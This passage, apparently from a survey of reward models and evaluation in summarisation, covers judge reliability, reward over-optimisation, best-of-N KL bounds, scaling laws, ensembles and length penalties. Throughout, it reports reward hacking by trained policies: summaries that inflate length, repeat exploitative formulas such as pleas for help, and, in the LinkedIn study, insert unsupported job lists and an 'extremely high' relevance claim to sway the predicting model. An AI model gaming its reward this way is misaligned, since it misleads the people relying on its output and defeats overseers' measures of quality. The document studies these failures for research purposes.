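| Judge | Training | Overall | Faithful to the reviews | Suited to the persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (source of the reward) | Supervised | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-235B (source of the reward) | Supervised, then reward | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.89 |
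| gpt-oss-120b | Supervised | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Supervised, then reward | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

Both judges preferred the reward-trained policy overall, but they disagreed on whether its summaries had become more faithful to the reviews. Qwen3-235B, whose judgements were used for training, rated the summaries as less faithful after training but a much better fit to the persona. The training prompt was about how well a summary matched the persona's values, so the policy may have become less accurate as it got better at matching them. The other judge's scores do not support this explanation.

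Feng and Jiang point out that it is circular to evaluate a policy with the kind of model that trained it, so they also asked three people to rank the summaries for ten products. They put the reward-trained policy first 80% of the time and agreed fairly well with each other. They also gave its summaries 4.8 out of 5 for trustworthiness, but they rated only the summaries they had already ranked first, so the score overstates how trustworthy they would have found the policy's summaries in general. With only ten products, the study supports the general preference but can't settle the disagreement about faithfulness.

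### Prompted judges against a trained scorer

Gehrmann tested model judges on faithfulness using SEAHORSE, a collection of human judgements of summaries in several languages. He gave various language models the instructions that the human raters had received and asked them, for each of 7,793 summaries, whether the source supported the summary, yes or no.

The prompted models' answers correlated with the human labels at 0.42 to 0.50 and matched them on 70% to 74% of summaries. A dedicated scorer, an older language model fine-tuned on SEAHORSE's own ratings, reached a correlation of 0.59, but it had the advantage of learning from the same kind of labels as those in the test. For tasks without such labels, a prompted judge may still be the best choice, since Gehrmann found that such judges outperformed a general entailment classifier.

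The two most advanced models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed on 89% of the summaries, while human raters agree with each other on 73%. If two models each match the human labels 70% to 74% of the time and agree with each other 89% of the time, they must both contradict the label on 21% to 24% of summaries. If their errors were independent, they would both contradict it on only 7% to 9%.

Some of these labels are probably wrong. Under the simple model used earlier for Stiennon and colleagues' raters, 73% agreement means a single rater is right about 84% of the time. Two perfect judges would then both contradict the label on about 16% of summaries. The cases beyond that 16% suggest that the two models share some mistakes, and Gehrmann concludes that they rely on similar features of the text. If so, evaluating a policy with a judge from a different company is a weaker check than it seems, because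 a policy that has learned to exploit one judge may also mislead the other.

The wider evidence is mixed. Gehrmann cites Huang and colleagues (2025), who found that model judges outperformed dedicated scorers in a similar test, and Bavaresco and colleagues (2025), who found that model judges' ratings of summaries correlated poorly with human ratings. He considers it an open question whether judges have caught up with trained scorers at this task.

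Results were also split in a translation test, where the task was to pick the better of two translations of similar quality. CometKiwi, a 2022 metric with 550 million parameters, chose correctly more often than GPT-4o for translations into German (68% against 61%) and Chinese (86% against 80%). It was much less accurate than GPT-4o for translations into English from German (59% against 71%) and Chinese (59% against 77%).

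### Two fields with the same problem

Gehrmann uses these experiments to argue that research on reward models and evaluation metrics faces the same problems. Developers in both fields have to collect reliable ratings, keep their models from relying on accidental features such as length, and test whether the scores are right. Yet fewer than 10% of each field's citations are to papers from the other. Gehrmann's example from summarisation is Stiennon and colleagues' study, which compared human preferences with ROUGE but not with newer metrics of meaning, and did not use existing collections of human ratings.

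The separation also affects how researchers test reward models. Benchmarks usually measure how often a model picks the best of several outputs. They do not test whether the size of the gap between two scores is meaningful, although training methods depend on it. Gehrmann suggests this may be one reason why a reward model's benchmark results often fail to predict the quality of a policy trained with it.

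He recommends that the two fields share methods and test each other's models, but opposes merging them. If everyone relied on the same few scores for both training and evaluation, Goodhart's law would undermine the evaluations too.

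## What happens when a policy is trained hard against a reward

A reward that matches human judgement on ordinary summaries can still lead a policy to write bad ones, because training pushes the policy towards summaries with unusually high rewards. Training harder produces more summaries that are unusually good, but also more that score highly only because the reward doesn't penalise their faults.

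### Selecting for quality and for error

Suppose that the true quality of a policy's summaries follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the reward equals true quality plus an independent error with the same spread. If one draws several summaries and keeps the one with the highest reward, the averages for the winner are as follows:

| Summaries drawn | Reward | True quality | Error | True quality if a rare flaw exists |
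|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.02 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | −0.62 |

Half of the winner's reward is error, because quality and error vary equally. The general rule comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. (Leo Gao of OpenAI is not the Gao of the Darmstadt studies.) When both averages are zero, a summary with reward $r$ has an expected quality of

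$$r \times \frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality} + \text{variance of error}}$$

With errors of this kind, selecting harder brings less improvement than the reward suggests, but it never makes the summaries worse.

The last column also assumes that one summary in 100 has a flaw that earns it a reward of 6, although its true quality is −2. Such a summary turns up in about 10% of sets of ten and 63% of sets of 100, and it nearly always wins. Going from ten draws to 100 raises the winner's average reward from 2.5 to 5.1, but its average quality falls below that of a summary drawn at random. A test on ordinary summaries would do little to reveal this problem, because the reward would still have a correlation of 0.56 with true quality, slightly higher than Böhm and colleagues' best reward model achieved with its raters.

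Gao and colleagues use "regressional Goodhart" to mean selecting for random error in the reward, and "extremal Goodhart" to mean failures on text unlike anything in the reward model's training data. They attribute actual declines in quality mainly to extremal Goodhart.

### Best-of-N selection

The procedure in this example is best-of-N selection: draw $N$ summaries from a policy, score them all, and output the one with the highest reward. It changes no parameters, so researchers can use it to test a reward at any strength they choose. Its KL distance from the original policy is

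$$\text{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

To see why, let $u$ be the share of the policy's summaries that a given summary outscores. For a single draw, every value of $u$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For the winner of $N$ draws, the density is $N u^{N-1}$, because any of the $N$ draws can win and the other $N-1$ must all score lower. The KL distance is the average of $\log (N u^{N-1})$ for the winner. The average of $\log u$ for the winner is $-1/N$, so the KL distance is $\log N - (N-1)/N$.

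With $N = 64$ the distance is 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.2 nats. Doubling $N$ adds only about 0.7 nats. The derivation assumes that no two outputs tie, and in *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) describe the formula as an upper bound.

### Past the peak, as judged by people

Stiennon and colleagues used human judges to measure over-optimisation. They trained a range of policies with PPO against an earlier version of their 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, which had learned from about 47,000 comparisons, and varied the KL penalty coefficient, $\beta$. Small changes in $\beta$ greatly changed how far a policy ended from the supervised model: 3.8 nats at 0.10, 9.4 nats at 0.07 and 19 nats at 0.05. The furthest policy was 250 nats away.

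Labellers compared the policies' summaries with the reference summaries. Light optimisation against the reward model improved the policies' summaries. With further optimisation, labellers preferred them less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually its predictions were negatively correlated with labellers' actual preferences.

Stiennon and colleagues published eight summaries from an over-optimised policy. The reference summary for one post says that its author is 28, lives in San Jose and would like to learn gymnastics. The policy's summary begins: "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". All eight summaries contain three question marks in a row, the words "negatively effecting" and a "pls". The ones about an unrepaired fridge, a job search and a roommate's rent all mention a "tried reasonable compromise" that appears in none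 of the references. Stiennon and colleagues note that the summaries still convey the rough gist of the posts. The pleas for help may exploit the same error as the smaller reward model's preference for summaries that end in "What should I do?". The output of Paulus and colleagues' ROUGE-trained policy was also unreadable, but it consisted of fragments rather than a repeated formula.

In another experiment, Stiennon and colleagues drew up to 2,048 summaries per post from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model and selected the best according to ROUGE or one of three reward models. Labellers' preference for the summaries selected by ROUGE peaked with fewer samples, and at a substantially lower level, than their preference for those selected by any of the reward models. ROUGE did worse even though it uses the reference summary, which the reward models never receive.

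All the candidates came from the same model, so the rewards must account for the difference. A better reward can therefore be optimised further before quality suffers, but this does not make any learned reward safe to optimise hard. One of the three reward models in this test is apparently the same early version that led to nonsense summaries when PPO optimised against it. Best-of-2,048 selection moves only 6.6 nats from the supervised model, and reaching 250 nats this way would take about 10<sup>109</sup> draws per post.

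### Longer summaries, higher rewards

The best-measured exploit in summarisation is length. When labellers improved a summary by making it shorter, other labellers preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but Stiennon and colleagues' 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. An appendix to the study gives slightly different figures for these edits, 76.2% and 66.0%. When the edits made a summary longer, people preferred the edited version 88.6% of the time and the reward model scored it higher 89.2% of the time. People therefore share some of the reward model's bias towards length, but the gap between the two kinds of edit is 12 percentage points for people and 23 for the reward model.

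A small bias in the reward can cause a large change in the policy. Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models on the same Reddit comparisons, in which the preferred summaries are only slightly longer than the rejected ones. After PPO training, their policy's summaries were twice as long as before and far longer than the preferred summaries in the data. The longest series of characters that a summary shared with its post, in order but with gaps allowed, also doubled in length. They interpret this as more copying, although a summary twice as long would have more matching characters anyway.

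Gao and colleagues suggest how a reward model could acquire such a bias. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model can learn to reward length itself. Selecting for length then adds words without adding information.

### How far a reward can be pushed

Collecting enough human judgements to trace whole curves would be very expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a reward model of six billion parameters, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to general written instructions. The researchers trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, optimised policies against the small models, and measured the results with the gold model. With $d$ for the square root of the KL distance, two formulas fitted the gold scores:

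$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the initial gain and $\beta$ describes how quickly further optimisation does harm. This $\beta$ is not the KL coefficient. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2, the peak is at 6.25 nats with a gold score of 1.25, and by 25 nats the whole gain has disappeared. Halving $\beta$ would move the peak to 25 nats and double its height.

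Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. Training them on more comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. A policy with six billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion but peaked at almost the same distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to $N = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $N = 60{,}000$.

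Reinforcement learning moved much further in KL than best-of-N for the same effect, so a safe distance for one method is a poor guide to a safe distance for the other. The two methods' gold scores were more similar at equal reward than at equal KL. Stiennon and colleagues had already found that people judged best-of-N and PPO summaries with the same average reward to be of similar quality.

The gold model supplies the labels and scores the result, so the experiment leaves out errors in human labelling, such as the shortcut that Ziegler and colleagues' labellers appear to have taken.

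Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a model in which the true rewards follow a bell curve. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, $K$ the KL distance allowed and $M$ the number of comparisons, the improvement over the starting policy is at most

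$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are possible answers to a given prompt. The logarithm arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses. Even a policy that learned everything from them could do no better than pick the best relevant one, and the best of $n$ draws from a bell curve improves only with the square root of $\log n$.

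Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, 600 to 300,000 comparisons and best-of-N selection with N up to 8,192. For their smallest reward model, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score and $\log M$ explained 99.0%, which is too close to tell which fits better. Growth in proportion to $M$ explained only 57%. With realistic label noise, $\log M$ fitted the smallest model slightly better than its square root did.

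Either way, more data brings rapidly diminishing returns. The square root of $\log M$ is only 40% larger at 300,000 comparisons than at 600. The theory also implies that the KL limit should grow with $\log M$, so ten times as many comparisons would justify about 2.3 extra nats, but it doesn't determine the limit itself. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing responses to general chat prompts, and left policy training and tests with human preferences to future work.

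A reward's accuracy on existing pairs does not show how well it will hold up under optimisation, so *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) treats the accuracy of model judges separately from the quality of the policies trained on their verdicts. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that greater reasoning capacity does not necessarily make a judge more robust against over-optimisation.

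### KL penalties and fresh labels

A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves but does not correct the reward. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, policies at the same KL distance had the same gold score whatever the penalty, so the penalty acted like early stopping. They caution that this may depend on their settings. Someone still has to choose when to stop, and the reward can't be used to make that choice because it keeps rising.

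Collecting new human comparisons of the policy's own outputs corrects the reward, at least for the errors the policy has already exploited. Stiennon and colleagues did this after training policies on their early reward model. They added roughly 17,600 comparisons, about 12,000 of which included a summary from one of those policies. They then trained the final policies using reward models trained on the enlarged dataset, and labellers preferred these policies' summaries to the references. They had also improved their training settings and cleaned the data, so it is unknown how much the new labels contributed.

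Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of repeating this process. If the policy covers the same total distance in $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, the gold score rises by

$$\beta\, d \log k$$

Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four. Retraining does not reduce the random error included in $\alpha$. The 2026 survey repeats the conclusion that the gains diminish, but Gao and colleagues calculated this by assuming that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round, and did not run the experiment.

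### Several reward models at once

If different reward models make different mistakes, combining their scores should make each mistake harder to exploit. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this on summaries. For each model size, they pre-trained five copies of T5, a language model, that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the TL;DR comparisons to get 25 reward models.

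On new pairs of summaries, the largest of these models were almost equally accurate, at about 71%. But when two models from different pre-training runs scored the same 16 summaries, they gave their top scores to different summaries more than half the time. Training a policy on one of the models increased the disagreement, because the policy shifted towards summaries that model scored highly.

The preference loss allows each reward model to add its own constant to the scores of all summaries of a post, which would make a median or minimum across models meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small term to the loss that keeps the two rewards in each pair centred on zero. Averaging the five models' scores worked about as well as more cautious rules, such as subtracting the standard deviation from the average.

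With best-of-N selection, the summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the supervised model's 85.3% of the time on average. An ensemble of five reward models from the same pre-training run reached 87.3%, and an ensemble of five from different runs reached 90%. No people judged these summaries. The win rates come from a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, which may share the smaller models' errors. The ensembles also did better when judged by PaLM 2, a language model not trained on the comparisons. But the policies trained with PPO showed more over-optimisation when judged by PaLM 2 than when judged by the larger reward model.

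Ensembles failed wherever their members shared a bias. Summary length doubled with an ensemble of five reward models from different pre-training runs, because all five gave longer summaries higher scores. With an entailment reward on XSum news articles, as in Roit and colleagues' work, the shared bias instead quickly made summaries shorter and left fewer numbers in them, presumably because a vague statement is less likely to contradict the article.

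Pre-training several models also takes a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists alternatives that need less, including several output layers on one shared network, small sets of added weights, and averaging the parameters of several reward models. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, the work they knew of on added weights and parameter averaging used models with the same pre-training. In their tests, ensembles of such models were less effective than ensembles of models pre-trained separately.

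### Charging for length, and a summariser that rewards confidence

When designers know about an exploit, they can penalise it directly, as Zhang and colleagues did with SumOne's small length penalty. A summariser at LinkedIn needed a stricter penalty. In *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with 1.7 billion parameters to summarise a member's profile, job applications and searches. A larger, fixed model reads only the summary and a new job advertisement and predicts whether the member will apply. The policy receives a reward when the prediction is correct.

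Without a limit, the summaries grew so fast that the researchers stopped training early. Asking for two or three sentences in the prompt slowed the growth but did not end it. They then subtracted

$$10^{-5} \times (\text{tokens} - 150)^2$$

from the reward of any summary longer than 150 tokens. This costs 0.025 at 200 tokens and 0.9 at 450, and it held the average at about 150. The policy also began adding a paragraph with a list of jobs the member might like, which helped the predicting model but did not always have support in the member's data. A deduction of 1 for writing more than one paragraph stopped this.

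The choice of reward caused a subtler problem. Arora and colleagues compared a reward of 1 for a correct prediction with a reward based on the predicting model's confidence. For a member who did apply, the latter is

$$\log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no})$$

and for one who did not, the sign is reversed. If the member applied, raising the probability of "yes" from 0.8 to 0.98 increases this reward from 1.39 to 3.89, although the prediction was already correct. The policy therefore has a reason to keep whatever makes the prediction more certain and drop details that change it only slightly.

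Arora and colleagues found that the resulting summaries concentrated on the member's activities and included little from the other sources. In their example, a system administrator's summary under the simpler reward lists skills in Linux, Azure and network security. Under the confidence reward, the summary repeats that the member has applied for similar jobs and then states that the member's relevance score is "extremely high". That statement gives an employer no information about the member, but it could influence the model's prediction.

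OpenAI's o1 model rated the summaries, and human annotators checked its ratings. The table also includes a third reward, for ranking several jobs in the right order:

| Reward | Accuracy | Coverage of sources | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct prediction | 89.5% | 80.7% | 94% |
| Confidence in the prediction | 84.7% | 80.1% | 75% |
| Correct ranking of several jobs | 89% | 78.7% | 96% |

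All three rewards rose during training, so the training curves did not show that one policy was worse. The ratings clearly show the loss of accuracy and the repetition, but coverage hardly changed. Coverage measures the share of sources that a summary reflects, and the profile may count even if the summary mentions it only briefly. So the evidence that the summaries became narrower comes mainly from the researchers' own reading.
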